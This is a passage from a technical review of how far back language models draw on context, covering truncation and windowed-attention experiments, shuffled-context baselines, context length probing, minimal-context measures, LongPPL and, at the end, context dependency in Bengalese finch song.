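Most of the 0.222-nat difference between the first two rows came from having no effective way to carry distant information. Replacing half the windowed layers with recurrent ones removed almost four-fifths of the difference without adding any attention link longer than 127 positions. At most the remaining 0.048 nats came from the lack of direct attention to distant code, and some of that may come from other differences between the two kinds of layer.

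The combined model had better perplexity with the longer window but was better at retrieving planted facts with the shorter one. Averaged over retrieval tasks and text lengths, it was right about 34% of the time with a 128-token window and 18% with a 2,048-token window. On the simplest tasks, in texts of 131,000 tokens, it scored around 30% with the shorter window and close to zero with the longer one.

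Cabannes and colleagues explain this by what each model had to learn. With a 2,048-token window, attention could reach most of the useful earlier tokens directly, so the recurrent layers had little need to store them. A 128-token window left many of those tokens out of reach, so the recurrent layers had to store their information. A model trained with 2,048-token windows and no recurrent layers retrieved facts about as well as the combined model with the same window, which suggests that the combined model hardly used its recurrent memory for this task. Longer windows also harmed retrieval in models that combined windowed layers with full-attention layers instead of recurrent ones.

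They then trained the combined model by choosing randomly between the two window sizes for each batch, and used only the longer window for the last tenth of training. Its perplexity fell to 2.502, lower than with any fixed window, and its retrieval was about as good as with the short window. In a version with 7 billion parameters, average retrieval accuracy was 37.9% with random windows, 34.8% with the short window and 29.5% with the long one.

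Random windows could also help with the test itself. A model trained with both window sizes should be disrupted less when its window is limited afterwards, because it has already trained with the shorter one. But random windows also change what the model learns to rely on, so the result would not apply to a model that had always trained with the longer window.

### What a windowed model can show about direct attention

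If a windowed model predicts as well as a full-attention model after equal training, models of that class don't need long attention links for that task. The distant tokens may still be necessary, since their information can reach the prediction without a direct long link. A model that mixes windowed and full-attention layers supports only the weaker conclusion that a few layers with long links are enough.

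If the windowed model does worse, long links were useful at that amount of training, provided nothing else changed. That condition is easy to violate. Xiong and colleagues trained models that fill in missing words using the text on both sides, and compared separate blocks of 256 tokens with overlapping windows that let each token attend to equally many others. Overlap lowered perplexity from 3.52 to 3.39. Xiong and colleagues thought this was probably mainly because fewer tokens were at the edge of a block, with context on only one side, rather than because more distant text helped.

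Even if a model trained with a short attention window predicts well, a full-attention model may still use distant text, because the two can learn different methods. Suppose a story names a ship on its first page and again on its tenth. A full-attention model might attend directly from the tenth page to the first. A model trained with a short window might learn to pass the name forward through the pages in between, and give it the same probability.

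Even a model with mostly short attention windows can depend on distant text. Yang's mixed model predicted as well as the full-attention model, and truncating its input to 128 tokens raised its loss by 0.20 nats, compared with 0.21 for the full-attention model.

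## How far back the average prediction keeps improving

Average loss on English web text is still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, and on books it is still falling after 64,000 tokens. A 2018 LSTM, by contrast, came within 1% of its best perplexity with 150 to 250 tokens of context. But the gains at longer contexts are small, and a falling curve alone doesn't show that any particular distant passage matters, since perplexity also falls with context on random tokens.

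### Loss by position in a text

Scheibner and colleagues ran four models on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, news and poetry. They used three released models, OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B, and trained the fourth themselves, with 1.7 billion parameters and at least a hundred times less data. For the main curve, they took 4,096 tokens from each of 30,000 long web pages and averaged the loss at each position, though their own model could take only 2,048 tokens. They measured context in characters because the models divide text into tokens differently.

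None of the four curves for web pages levelled off. Loss on Wikipedia also kept falling, though more slowly. Loss on poetry was much higher and seemed to plateau. The poetry strings had only 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters, but even a string that long may span several poems, which would limit how much its earliest lines could help prediction. Scheibner and colleagues left open whether the differences between genres come from the texts themselves or from how much similar text the models had trained on.

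This method takes far less compute than truncation because a single run gives the loss at every position. But it never restricts the window, so it measures each context length on a different token. The loss with 1,000 tokens of context is the loss on the 1,001st token, and the loss with 4,000 is the loss on the 4,001st. On the web text, every string began within 100 characters of the start of its page, so a longer context always meant a later position on the page. If pages tend to become more repetitive towards the end, the loss would also fall for that reason.

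*Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (Verma, Tomlin and Klein, 2023) gives an idea of how position alone affects prediction. Its trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it, yet the model's loss rose over the first 500 words of news articles in both English and Arabic. The loss of GPT-2, which was given the whole preceding article, dropped steeply at the start and then followed a different course in each collection. If web pages are like news articles, their later words are harder to predict from the immediate context, and the curves of Scheibner and colleagues understate the benefit of distant text. Some of the rise in the trigram model's loss may be an artefact, because the model used one placeholder for all rare words. These words are frequent at the start of articles, so the placeholder made openings look easier to predict than they are.

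Starting each string at an arbitrary point in the corpus also breaks the link between context length and position in the document. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, using small models trained from scratch. Over the first few tens of tokens, the loss fell roughly as a power of the context length n, with n^−0.325 on simple short stories and n^−0.265 on Wikipedia. Ten times as much context cut the loss to about 47% of its previous value on the stories and 54% on Wikipedia. Several transformer designs gave similar exponents, and the curves of a recurrent model agreed with them, which suggests that the exponent depends on the text rather than the kind of network.

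### The same targets with more context

A true restriction gives the same answer as the position curves, at much greater lengths. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, scored six whole books with three models that other researchers had adapted to long inputs. They limited the context to 2,000 tokens and then doubled it five times. The average losses, in nats, were:

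| Context (thousands of tokens) | Yi | YaRN | LongLoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.105 | 1.944 | 2.084 |
| 4 | 2.078 | 1.918 | 2.051 |
| 8 | 2.055 | 1.896 | 2.022 |
| 16 | 2.037 | 1.880 | 2.001 |
| 32 | 2.024 | 1.867 | 1.985 |
| 64 | 2.015 | 1.859 | 1.976 |

(The published table calls these values perplexities, but the accompanying formula averages the negative log probabilities without taking the exponential.)

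For Yi, the first doubling of the attention window lowered the loss by 0.027 nats and the last by 0.009, or about 0.9% in perplexity. The benefit declined a little less steeply for the tokens that had more text to gain from a longer window. Tokens near the start of a book had none, and the share of tokens whose loss changed at all fell from 96% at the first doubling to 75% at the last.

Hu and colleagues suggest that growing overconfidence may partly explain the lower loss, since longer contexts made the models' probabilities more concentrated even where they predicted the wrong token. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because the loss penalises it. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens and the one it ranks first is right 60% of the time. If it gives that token a probability of 0.6, its average loss is 0.97 bits. If it gives 0.9, the loss rises to 1.42 bits. More concentrated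 probabilities lower the average loss only if the model was underconfident before or if the extra text made its predictions more accurate. In the first case, the effect of the longer window comes from the model being mismatched to the short context, not from information in the distant text.

### Long-range gains come late in training

Scheibner and colleagues also tracked their own model's loss during training. The loss with short contexts quickly came close to its final value, while the loss with long contexts improved much more slowly. As training went on, the curve of loss against context length therefore became steeper at long context lengths. Testing the model earlier in training would have given a shorter effective context length for the same text.

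The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues offers a reason. To benefit from a token n positions back, a model has to detect how tokens at that distance are related, and the relation gets weaker as n grows. They found that the strongest correlations fall roughly as n^−β, with β about 0.88 for the short stories. The random error in estimating a correlation from P training tokens falls as P^−1/2. Setting the two equal gives the longest distance at which the correlations stand out from the noise:

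n* ∝ P^(1/2β)

With β = 0.88, doubling the usable distance requires about 3.4 times (2^1.76) as much training text. A model trained on little text would therefore have a flat curve beyond a short distance, even if the text has long dependencies.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of data and could test the relation only up to a few tens of tokens. Applying it to distances of thousands of tokens is a guess, and on Wikipedia the correlations already had a different slope beyond about 32 tokens.

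### Random tokens give a falling curve too

Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured perplexity on sequences of tokens drawn independently at random from the model's whole vocabulary, so no token could help to predict another. Perplexity still fell as the context grew, roughly as a power law, with a slope of about −1.27 for Llama 3.1 8B and −1.34 for Mistral 7B. The slope on natural text was similar.

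An ideal predictor would give every token in the vocabulary equal probability, so its loss would be the logarithm of the vocabulary size at every context length. Distant tokens carry no information about the next one (the conditional mutual information is zero), so perplexity falls only because the models' predictions move closer to this uniform distribution. Presumably the models start with predictions suited to ordinary text, which give most random tokens a tiny probability, and then spread probability more evenly as the random context grows.

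Something similar probably happens in ordinary documents. Verma and colleagues found that training GPT-2 further on news articles lowered its loss most at the beginning of articles. They attributed this to the unadapted model having to infer from context that the text is news, while the adapted model predicts news from the first word. Any part of an article would help with that inference, whatever the article is about.

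### Subtracting the benefit of shuffled text

To separate the benefit of the words' arrangement from the benefit of merely seeing more words, Barenholtz compared each context with a shuffled version of itself. The material was 449 documents in ten collections: English fiction, news and spontaneous speech, TED talks in five languages, and literary prose in Japanese and Finnish. The procedure for each document was:

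1. Take 30 tokens from the middle as the target.
2. Compute the target's perplexity with no context, and then with the preceding 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 tokens.
3. Repeat this with the same preceding tokens in random order, leaving the target itself intact.
4. For each increase in context, divide the fall in perplexity by the number of tokens added.
5. Subtract the shuffled result from the intact one. The difference, P(d), is the order-specific benefit per token at distance d.

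In an invented example, extending the context from 128 to 256 tokens lowers perplexity from 20.0 to 19.0 with intact text and from 30.0 to 29.8 with shuffled text. The order-specific benefit is then (1.0 − 0.2)/128, or about 0.006 per added token. Barenholtz's convention places this benefit at d = √(128 × 256) ≈ 181.

This design keeps the target the same at every context length, which separates the effect of context from that of position. Across the ten collections, P(d) fell approximately as d^−α, with an average α of 1.04, and was still positive at the longest distances. Barenholtz ran the main analysis with Llama 3.1 8B and found the same general pattern with Mistral 7B.

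The fits leave out distances below 10 tokens, where shuffling one or two words means very little, so each curve is fitted to seven points between about 11 and 724 tokens. A power law fitted best in eight collections, while the curves for Japanese prose and spontaneous English speech bent slightly downwards. The individual exponents ranged from 0.75 for Turkish talks (only 12 documents) to 1.31 for French talks (31 documents). In a smaller rerun that averaged 20 shuffles per context instead of one, these two exponents moved to 0.90 and 1.16, so much of the spread came from chance differences between shuffles.

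### Why an exponent of 1 gives each tenfold band equal influence

If the benefit per token is c/d, a token 500 positions back contributes a tenth as much as one 50 positions back. But there are ten times as many tokens between 100 and 1,000 positions back as between 10 and 100, and the two factors cancel. Adding up c/d over any tenfold band gives

∫ c/d dd from D to 10D = c ln 10 ≈ 2.3c

whatever the starting distance D. Summing token by token gives nearly the same result: 2.26c for positions 11 to 100 and 2.30c for positions 101 to 1,000.

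With an exponent α other than 1, each tenfold band contributes 10^(1−α) times as much as the one before it. For α = 1.04 that is 91%, so the bands contribute almost equally. When Barenholtz repeated the analysis with log probabilities instead of perplexities, the average exponent rose to 1.18, which means each band contributes only 66% as much as the previous one. The log version is more relevant here because it is in the units of the loss. The order-specific benefit therefore spreads widely over distance, but the bands contribute about equally only on the perplexity scale.

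An exponent of exactly 1 also couldn't hold indefinitely. Each tenfold increase in context would widen the loss gap between intact and shuffled text by the same amount. Loss can't go below zero, so the gap could grow without limit only if shuffled text made predictions worse without limit. With an exponent of 1.18, these increases add up to a finite total.

### What the subtraction leaves open

On random sequences, P(d) was close to zero at every distance, which confirms that the subtraction removes the spurious fall in perplexity. However, this result was guaranteed. Shuffling a sequence of independent random tokens produces another sequence of the same kind, so any model must have the same average perplexity on the intact and shuffled versions. This reasoning doesn't apply to natural text, because shuffling turns it into a different kind of input.

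A shuffled page is unlike almost anything in a model's training data. After 1,000 tokens of jumbled words, a model may predict more of them and give too little probability to the target, which is 30 tokens of normal prose. Longer shuffled contexts could strengthen this effect. Some of P(d) would then come from the baseline getting worse, or failing to improve, and not from predictions from intact text getting better. O'Connor and Andreas's retraining method would remove much of this problem, because a model trained on shuffled contexts would have learned that normal text follows them. Their models, trained this way, still benefited from the order of distant words.

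The baseline also shuffles the recent tokens along with the distant ones. With a 16-token context, the target still follows its 16 nearest tokens in shuffled order, but with a 1,024-token context, shuffling scatters those 16 across the whole context and can put distant tokens right before the target. When Sun and colleagues shuffled only the distant tokens, perplexity was slightly lower than with the original text.

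Barenholtz also ran a version of that experiment that shuffled one band of distances at a time and left everything nearer in place. The order within each band helped, but its benefit per token fell faster than the roughly 1/d decline, with a slope of about −1.3 and a downward curve. At that slope, each tenfold band contributes half as much as the one before. The 1/d decline therefore describes what a longer intact context adds over a completely shuffled one, not how much word order matters at a given distance.

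In eight of the collections, putting whole sentences in random order had almost no effect beyond 100 tokens. The advantage of intact sentences in random order over individually shuffled words declined much more slowly, with a slope of −0.78, and accounts for the long tail. Intact sentences can state facts that the target depends on, but they can also show the author's style or the genre in ways that a list of words cannot. Subtracting the shuffled-word condition therefore doesn't remove every benefit of recognising the kind of text. It also removes a genuine long-range benefit, because a name in the distant text is still there after shuffling.

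Barenholtz also deleted single sentences from the context of English fiction and TED talks. About 90% of deletions close to the target made the prediction worse, compared with 55% to 60% of deletions more than 500 tokens away. If deletions had only random effects, half would make the prediction worse, so most distant sentences have very little influence of their own.

### DNA and proteins

Barenholtz applied the same procedure to biological sequences to check that it doesn't produce a 1/d decline for every structured input. With a DNA model on sequences from human chromosome 21, P(d) was about a hundred times smaller than in language and went up and down with distance. With protein sequences, distant context did improve prediction, but a power law fitted poorly. The fitted exponent was 1.07 for a protein model with 151 million parameters and 0.74 for one with 2.7 billion.

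These results make it unlikely that the procedure alone creates the pattern. Comparing the sizes of the drops in perplexity is less informative, because a model guessing among four DNA letters already has a perplexity of only about 4, which leaves little room for a drop. The biological models also differ from the language models in design and training, so Barenholtz's conclusion that the pattern is special to language needs to be tested on more kinds of sequence.

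### Uncertainty about the grammar

De Giuli explains the slow decline by proposing that distant text reveals which variant of a common grammar a document uses. This explanation builds on the Random Language Model, which generates sentences from grammars with randomly weighted rules. Some rules replace a hidden symbol with two others, much as a sentence divides into a subject and a predicate, and other rules turn the symbols into words. When the weights are unequal enough, a small set of rules is used most of the time, and the number of different rules that appear in K tokens grows roughly as K^a, with a below 1.

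Because each new rule reveals one bit about the document's grammar, the excess loss from not knowing that grammar follows the slope of K^a:

excess loss ∝ K^(a−1)

For OLMo on web text, De Giuli's fit gives a = 0.363, so ten times as much context reduces the excess to 10^−0.637, or 23%, of its previous value. The excess never reaches zero because there is always some rule the document hasn't used yet.

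This account fits Barenholtz's sentence experiments rather well. Once the grammar is fixed, the sentences are independent, so their order carries no information, but shuffling the words within them destroys the evidence about its rules. The account doesn't explain why sentence order mattered within the last 100 tokens.

The fit to the loss curves supports the idea that information about the document accumulates slowly, but it can't establish how much each rule contributes. De Giuli found that the fit is equally good if each new rule reveals only a twentieth as much information. The estimated number of hidden symbols then rises from about 70 to about 10,000, which agrees with a separate estimate from word frequencies.

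They also leave open whether the loss would eventually stop falling. De Giuli's fits include a floor, at 0.69 bits per character for Wikipedia and 1.20 for poetry, so the plateau in poetry would be a higher floor. Scheibner and colleagues consider their web curves compatible with a loss that falls to zero, as Wolfgang Hilberg conjectured in 1990 from Shannon's data. Hilberg's suggested rate, 1/√N for N characters, is clearly too fast, because it would cut the loss to a tenth between 100 and 10,000 characters, while the measured loss on web text fell by about half at most.

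Measuring how much one half of a text reveals about the other can't settle the matter either. *L²M* (2025) distinguishes Hilberg's original conjecture, in which the total entropy of L tokens grows as L^β with β below 1, from a relaxed one in which only the mutual information between the two halves grows that way. Suppose the total entropy is hL + AL^β, where h is the floor. The information that the halves share is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole:

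2[h(L/2) + A(L/2)^β] − [hL + AL^β] = A(2^(1−β) − 1)L^β

The level at which a text's loss stops falling cancels out of the mutual information between its halves, so a text whose loss falls to zero can have the same mutual information as one whose loss stops at 0.7 bits.

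## Which individual predictions need distant text

Some predictions can depend heavily on distant text even when the average window effect is small. Suppose the loss on one token in a hundred rises by one bit when the model can't use the distant text, and the loss on the other 99 doesn't change. Average loss then rises by 0.01 bits and perplexity by about 0.7%. That perplexity increase is below the 1% margin often used to define effective context length, so an experimenter using that margin would conclude that the distant text made no difference.

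When perplexity rises by only 1%, the effect on single tokens can still be much larger. A 1% rise is an average of 0.0144 bits per token, or about 14 bits per thousand tokens. That total could come from fourteen tokens each losing half their probability, or from one token falling from near certainty to a probability of 1 in 20,000. To find such cases, researchers have to compare losses on particular kinds of words or on single tokens.

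### Words that kept improving after the average stopped

Sun and colleagues studied which predictions need distant text in 2021, using the Routing Transformer, a model with 490 million parameters that accepts up to 8,192 tokens. Most of its heads attend only to nearby text. In the top two layers, some heads instead sort queries and keys into clusters, and each position can attend to earlier tokens in its own cluster, however distant. Sun and colleagues compared the full model with a version in which every head had a 256-token attention window.

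The test used 49 books from PG-19, a collection of works published before 1919. It scored 220,000 target tokens, all near the end of long inputs, so each target had about the same amount of context. The Routing Transformer's average perplexity levelled off after 2,000 tokens of context. Its lead over the windowed version was about the same at every context length, so most of it came from better use of nearby text.

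Predictions for some groups of tokens kept improving as the context grew. About 22,000 target tokens had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens back, and their perplexity kept falling up to the 8,000-token limit. The model also got better at predicting the later pieces of split words, such as "cade" and "ro" in "Trocadero", until the context reached about 5,000 tokens. Predictions for another 36,000 targets that did not appear anywhere in the preceding text also improved up to about 5,000 tokens, so the benefit did not come only from copying.

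Rare tokens are a real case of the dilution in the opening example. They made up 9% of the targets, and their perplexity fell from about 1,200 with 2,000 tokens of context to 1,180 with 5,000. That is a drop of 0.017 nats on those tokens but only 0.0015 nats on the overall average. (With still more context, their perplexity went back up to 1,200.)

Continuous fiction benefited from up to about 5,000 tokens of context, unlike magazines, textbooks and collections of short pieces. It's hard to tell whether fiction or continuity matters more, because only 11 books had one property without the other, while 13 had both and 25 had neither.

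### What the model took from the distant text

Sun and colleagues then altered the distant text by either shuffling its words or replacing it with a passage from another book. Neither change had much effect on average perplexity as long as the last 2,000 tokens stayed intact, but both harmed predictions of words last seen more than 2,000 tokens back. With 6,000 tokens altered, perplexity on those words was 172 after shuffling and 174 after replacement. It is surprising that these figures are so close, because shuffling keeps the earlier mentions in the text while replacement removes most of them. The model apparently needed some of the surrounding order to use a distant mention.

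A more selective test deleted only the distant mentions of the target words. This raised the loss on words with no nearer mention but did not change it on words that also appeared in the last 2,000 tokens. The control deleted the same number of random tokens.

The clearest single case is a chapter heading in the novel *Keith of the Border*, where "Chapter V" comes 2,300 tokens after "Chapter IV". When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the "V" in the later one rose by more than 10. The model was therefore using the distant heading to predict the chapter number. Deleting the earlier heading would probably have raised the loss less, because the altered heading suggested that "VI" would come next.

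The same model failed at tasks with longer passages. When Sun and colleagues pasted an exact copy of the target passage into the context, the copy helped a great deal if it was within the last 512 tokens and not at all if it was more than 2,000 tokens back. They also had the model choose the true continuation of a text from six 128-token passages, all from the same book. Context beyond 2,000 tokens did not improve its choices, and the windowed version did about equally well.

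### Newer models

The plateau at 2,000 tokens was found in models from 2021, but in the three models that Hu and colleagues tested in 2024, average loss was still falling at 64,000 tokens. When the context grew from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, 53% to 55% of tokens became easier to predict and 44% to 45% became harder. When it grew from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, 40% to 45% became easier and 35% to 42% became harder.

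Hu and colleagues concluded that a large share of tokens benefit from distant text. Counting the tokens that become easier to predict doesn't establish this, because almost any change to the input slightly raises or lowers most probabilities. Adding text from an unrelated book would also, by chance, make many tokens easier to predict. A better measure would be how far the improvements from distant text exceed those from unrelated text.

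Hu and colleagues' comparison of different kinds of tokens is more informative. Nouns and adjectives gained most from longer contexts, while function words and punctuation generally gained least. For each target token, they also counted how often the five-token phrase ending in it occurred in the newly added text, relative to the text the model already had. Predictions tended to improve more when this ratio was higher, with a rank correlation between 0.31 and 0.36 in the three models, even when the added text was more than 32,000 tokens back.

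In these models, the first piece of a split word usually gained more from distant text than the later pieces. This makes sense if distant text helps a model choose a name and the first piece makes the rest easy to guess. In the Routing Transformer, the first pieces were much harder to predict and improved only up to about 5,000 tokens of context, so this older model may not have been good enough at choosing the name.

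### Context length probing

Comparing groups still averages over many tokens. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, measured how the prediction of each token changes as the context grows by one token at a time. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Choose a maximum context length, in their case 1,023 tokens.
2. Run the model on a segment of that length, starting at the first token of the document. The run gives a prediction after one token of context, another after two, and so on up to 1,023.
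3. Move the start of the segment forward by one token and run the model again, until the segments have covered the document.
4. For each target, collect its predictions from all the segments that contain the text just before it. Together they show how the prediction changes from one token of context to 1,023.

A document of N tokens takes N runs, because each run gives predictions for many context lengths. Testing each combination of predicted token and context length separately would take about a thousand times as many runs. Moving the segment k tokens at a time reduces the number of runs by a further factor of k, but then shows only the combined effect of each block of k context tokens. The method is a form of truncation, since the model processes every segment from scratch. It requires only the model's output probabilities.

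Cífka and Liutkus mainly compared whole probability distributions instead of the loss on the actual next token. Let D(c) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction with the maximum context and the prediction with the last c tokens. The importance of the token c places back is the amount by which D falls when that token enters the context:

importance = D(c − 1) − D(c)

In one of the paper's examples, an owl swoops through a dining room and a woman runs away. The passage ends by describing her as "mortally afraid of birds". "Owl" and "swooped" were among the words that most changed the prediction of "birds". If D were 2.1 bits just before "owl" entered the context and 0.9 bits just after (invented values), the importance of "owl" would be 1.2 bits.

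The score measures what a token adds to the information in the text that follows it, so a distant name scores low if it also appears near the predicted token. A positive score means that the token moved the prediction towards the one the model makes with the maximum context. That prediction may be wrong, so the token didn't necessarily improve the result. The experimenter can find out which predictions need distant text by computing the loss from the same runs.

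In eight documents, the average loss of GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J fell mostly between 8 and 256 tokens of context. For most parts of speech, GPT-J's loss leveled off after 16 to 64 tokens. Proper nouns, however, were the hardest words to predict with little context, became easier than common nouns at 162 tokens, and kept getting easier after that. The sample was only about 20,000 tokens of English, partly because the method takes a lot of computing. The whole project used 318 core-days.

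### How much text is enough for a correct prediction

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, turned the question round and looked for the shortest context with which a model gets the next token right. They defined the *minimal context length* of a prediction as the smallest number of recent tokens that satisfies two conditions:

- the model gives the actual next token the highest probability;
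- that probability is at least 0.2 above the second highest.

They used three models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2 7B, and six datasets. For Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia, they took positions in the first 1,000 tokens of each document. For government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, they took positions with 6,000 to 7,000 tokens before them. They sampled 100 positions in each of 100 documents per dataset, and kept only predictions that met both conditions with the full context.

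For each prediction, the search started with the last 32 tokens and added 16 tokens at a time in short documents or 64 in long ones. It stopped at the first length that met both conditions. In the long documents, "at most 96 tokens" means that the prediction succeeded at one of the first two lengths. Because the search starts at 32 tokens and stops at the first success, it can't show whether fewer tokens would have been enough or whether a little more context would have changed the model's prediction.

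Vakilian and colleagues found that 75% to 80% of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens, though elsewhere in the paper they give the range as about 80% to 90%. The number of predictions fell steeply as the minimal context length increased, in all three models and all six datasets. They found the same pattern in seven languages besides English, in mathematical and medical texts, in code, and later in a newer model, Qwen3 8B.

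### What the 75% to 80% leaves out

The percentage applies only to tokens that the model already predicted correctly and confidently. Vakilian and colleagues don't report how many tokens they discarded. If 40% of all tokens passed the filter, for example, and 78% of those needed only nearby text, that would be 31% of all tokens. The 60% that failed the filter would be untested.

Distant text matters for some of the discarded tokens. A model may fail on a token because it can't use the distant passage that determines it. Distant text may also raise a name's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, a gain of 6.6 bits, without making it the model's first choice. Other discarded tokens are hard to predict from any context. The filter therefore makes it uncertain how the percentage would change if all tokens were included, and it weakens the broader conclusion about how much context natural language needs.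 Vakilian and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the measure is defined only for tokens that a model predicts well.

Distant text can improve a prediction that is already correct. Suppose that, given only the last 96 tokens, the model assigns the right token a probability of 0.5 and the runner-up 0.3. The prediction passes the test because the right token ranks first. If the full context raises that token's probability to 0.95, its loss drops by 0.93 bits.

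Vakilian and colleagues addressed part of this problem with a second measure, the *distributionally aware minimal context length*. It is the shortest context whose predicted distribution is close enough to the one from the full context, whatever the next token actually is. Before comparing the two, they can apply a decoding rule, such as keeping only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. They measured closeness with the Jensen–Shannon distance:

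distance = √(½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m))

Here p and q are the two distributions, m is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Identical distributions have a distance of zero. With two possible tokens and natural logarithms, the distance is 0.10 if the first token's probability is 0.9 in one distribution and 0.8 in the other, and 0.18 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. Vakilian and colleagues tried limits of 0.2 and 0.1.

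Matching the whole distribution took much more context. These are the shares of Llama 3's predictions for which a short context was enough:

| Text | Context | Correct and confident answer | Matching distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government reports | 96 tokens | 75% | 36% |
| News articles | 64 tokens | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | 64 tokens | 78% | 32% |

With the stricter limit of 0.1, many predictions matched only when the model had nearly the full text, especially when that text was short. So whether most predictions are local depends on what counts as the same prediction. The second measure also has a weakness, because distant text can change a distribution without making it more accurate.

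Vakilian and colleagues shortened the context by masking attention to the distant part, leaving the full input in place to preserve the position numbers. This adds some uncertainty because they don't say, in the main text or the appendix, whether the first tokens stayed visible or whether the mask applied at every remaining position. If the mask removed an attention sink, short contexts would have looked worse than they are, and the true share of local predictions would be higher. If the mask applied only at the last position, the tokens before it could still carry information from the hidden text, and 96 tokens would be an underestimate. They describe the procedure as simulating truncated contexts, which suggests that they hid the distant tokens from every remaining position.

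### Scoring only the tokens that benefit

If few tokens need distant text, average perplexity is a poor test of how well a model uses that text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) lists three studies in which models' perplexity on long texts did not match how well they understood those texts. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024), Fang, Wang and colleagues proposed LongPPL, the perplexity on only the tokens that benefit from distant text.

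In the first task, the model has to find a particular line in a long list and repeat the number on it. Most of the answer is a set phrase that the model can copy from the question, and only the number requires the distant line. Perplexity on the number closely tracked how often the model was right, while perplexity on the set phrase did not.

Ordinary text has no marked answers, so a separate model, the evaluator, has to select the tokens. It computes the log probability of each token twice, once with the full context and once with roughly the last 4,096 tokens, and keeps the token if:

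log P(full) − log P(short) > 2, and log P(full) > −2

The first condition requires the full context to make the token more than 7.4 times as probable. The second requires the token's probability with the full context to be above 0.135, which excludes tokens that remain hard to predict. Each tested model's perplexity is then computed on the selected tokens alone.

Fang and colleagues used Qwen2-72B as the evaluator and tested nine other models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens. They compared the results with scores on three benchmarks. LongBench consists mainly of realistic tasks, such as answering questions and writing summaries, while LongEval and RULER use artificial retrieval tasks. Since lower perplexity is better, a good measure should have a correlation close to −1 with the benchmark scores.

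| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All tokens, weighted by benefit | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

These are strong correlations, though nine models are a small sample. Tokenization probably explains part of ordinary perplexity's failure. The four models with perplexities above 5 all have larger vocabularies than the other five, and larger vocabularies tend to produce longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Tokenization can't explain all of the failure, because the rankings also differ among models with similar vocabularies. For example, CLEX-7B had a lower ordinary perplexity than FILM-7B (3.93 against 4.54) but a much higher LongPPL (3.54 against 2.51).

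The choice of evaluator strongly affects the scores. When each model selected its own tokens, the nine scores all fell between 1.64 and 1.92 and no longer distinguished strong models from weak ones. A model that uses distant text badly will select only the few tokens on which it happens to use that text well. Vakilian and colleagues' filter has a similar bias because each model also selected which predictions counted. A small evaluator can still work if it handles long texts well, as Llama 3.1 8B did.

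LongPPL always gives the tested model the full context, so it doesn't measure the effect of restricting that model's window. A low score means that the model predicts well where the *evaluator* benefited from distant text, but it might do so from nearby clues or from memory. LongPPL is also of little use for short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares strategies for short chains of reasoning and reports a rank correlation of about 0.6 for LongPPL, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

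Training experiments provide separate evidence that these tokens matter. Fang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B further on long books, giving each token up to five times the usual weight if distant text made it more probable. After 200 steps, its accuracy on LongEval was 46%, compared with 24% when trained with equal weights. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, also suspected that equal weights are partly why models struggle with long texts. *LoGo* (2026) varies attention between tokens, with a model that learns for each token whether to use the full context or only a local window.

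### Why the average still falls

Average loss can keep falling with longer context even if most predictions are local, because large gains on a small group of tokens are enough to lower it. Vakilian and colleagues sampled 5,000 positions in government reports, with 100 to 1,000 tokens of context, and used a test like Fang and colleagues' to label the tokens that gained more than 2 nats from text beyond the last 32 tokens. The error rates they report for a detector of these tokens imply that about 5% qualified. Unless other predictions got worse, those gains lower the average loss by at least 0.1 nats (about 10% in perplexity), even if the other 95% of predictions are entirely local.

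The share of predictions that need more context also shrinks slowly as the context grows. In the long documents, Vakilian and colleagues found that the number of predictions with a minimal length of ℓ fell roughly as ℓ^−1.5 to ℓ^−2. This implies that the share needing more than ℓ tokens falls roughly as ℓ^−0.5 to ℓ^−1. If 20% to 25% of predictions need more than 96 tokens, about 2% to 8% should need more than 960.

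A drop in average loss can come from large gains on a few tokens or from small gains on many predictions that were already correct. When Hu and colleagues extended one model's context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, its loss fell by 0.009 nats per token, or 9 nats per thousand tokens. Five gains of 1.8 nats in every thousand tokens would produce that drop, and so would 900 gains of 0.01 nats. Only the first case would mean that particular predictions depended strongly on text more than 32,000 tokens back, so experimenters should report the distribution of gains and losses across tokens as well as the average.

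## Results in birdsong and music

Most experiments on written language measure how well a model uses distant text. In birdsong and music, researchers have mainly used the same test to study the source of the sequence, for example to estimate how much of a bird's earlier singing influences its next sound. Such conclusions require both mismatch terms to be small, which is harder to achieve with a few hours of recordings than with billions of words.

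### Eight syllables in Bengalese finches

A finch's song consists of short sounds, called syllables, with brief silences between them. Morita, Koda and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring context dependency in birdsong using artificial neural networks*, tested how many earlier syllables a transformer needs to predict the next one:

1. Record 18 adult male Bengalese finches, each alone in a soundproof chamber, and cut the recordings into syllables. This gave about 462,000 complete syllables.
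2. Have a neural network sort the syllables into categories. The network assigns each sound to a category, then tries to reconstruct the sound from the category and the bird's identity. Because it receives the identity separately, the categories don't have to encode differences between individual voices. It settled on 37 categories.
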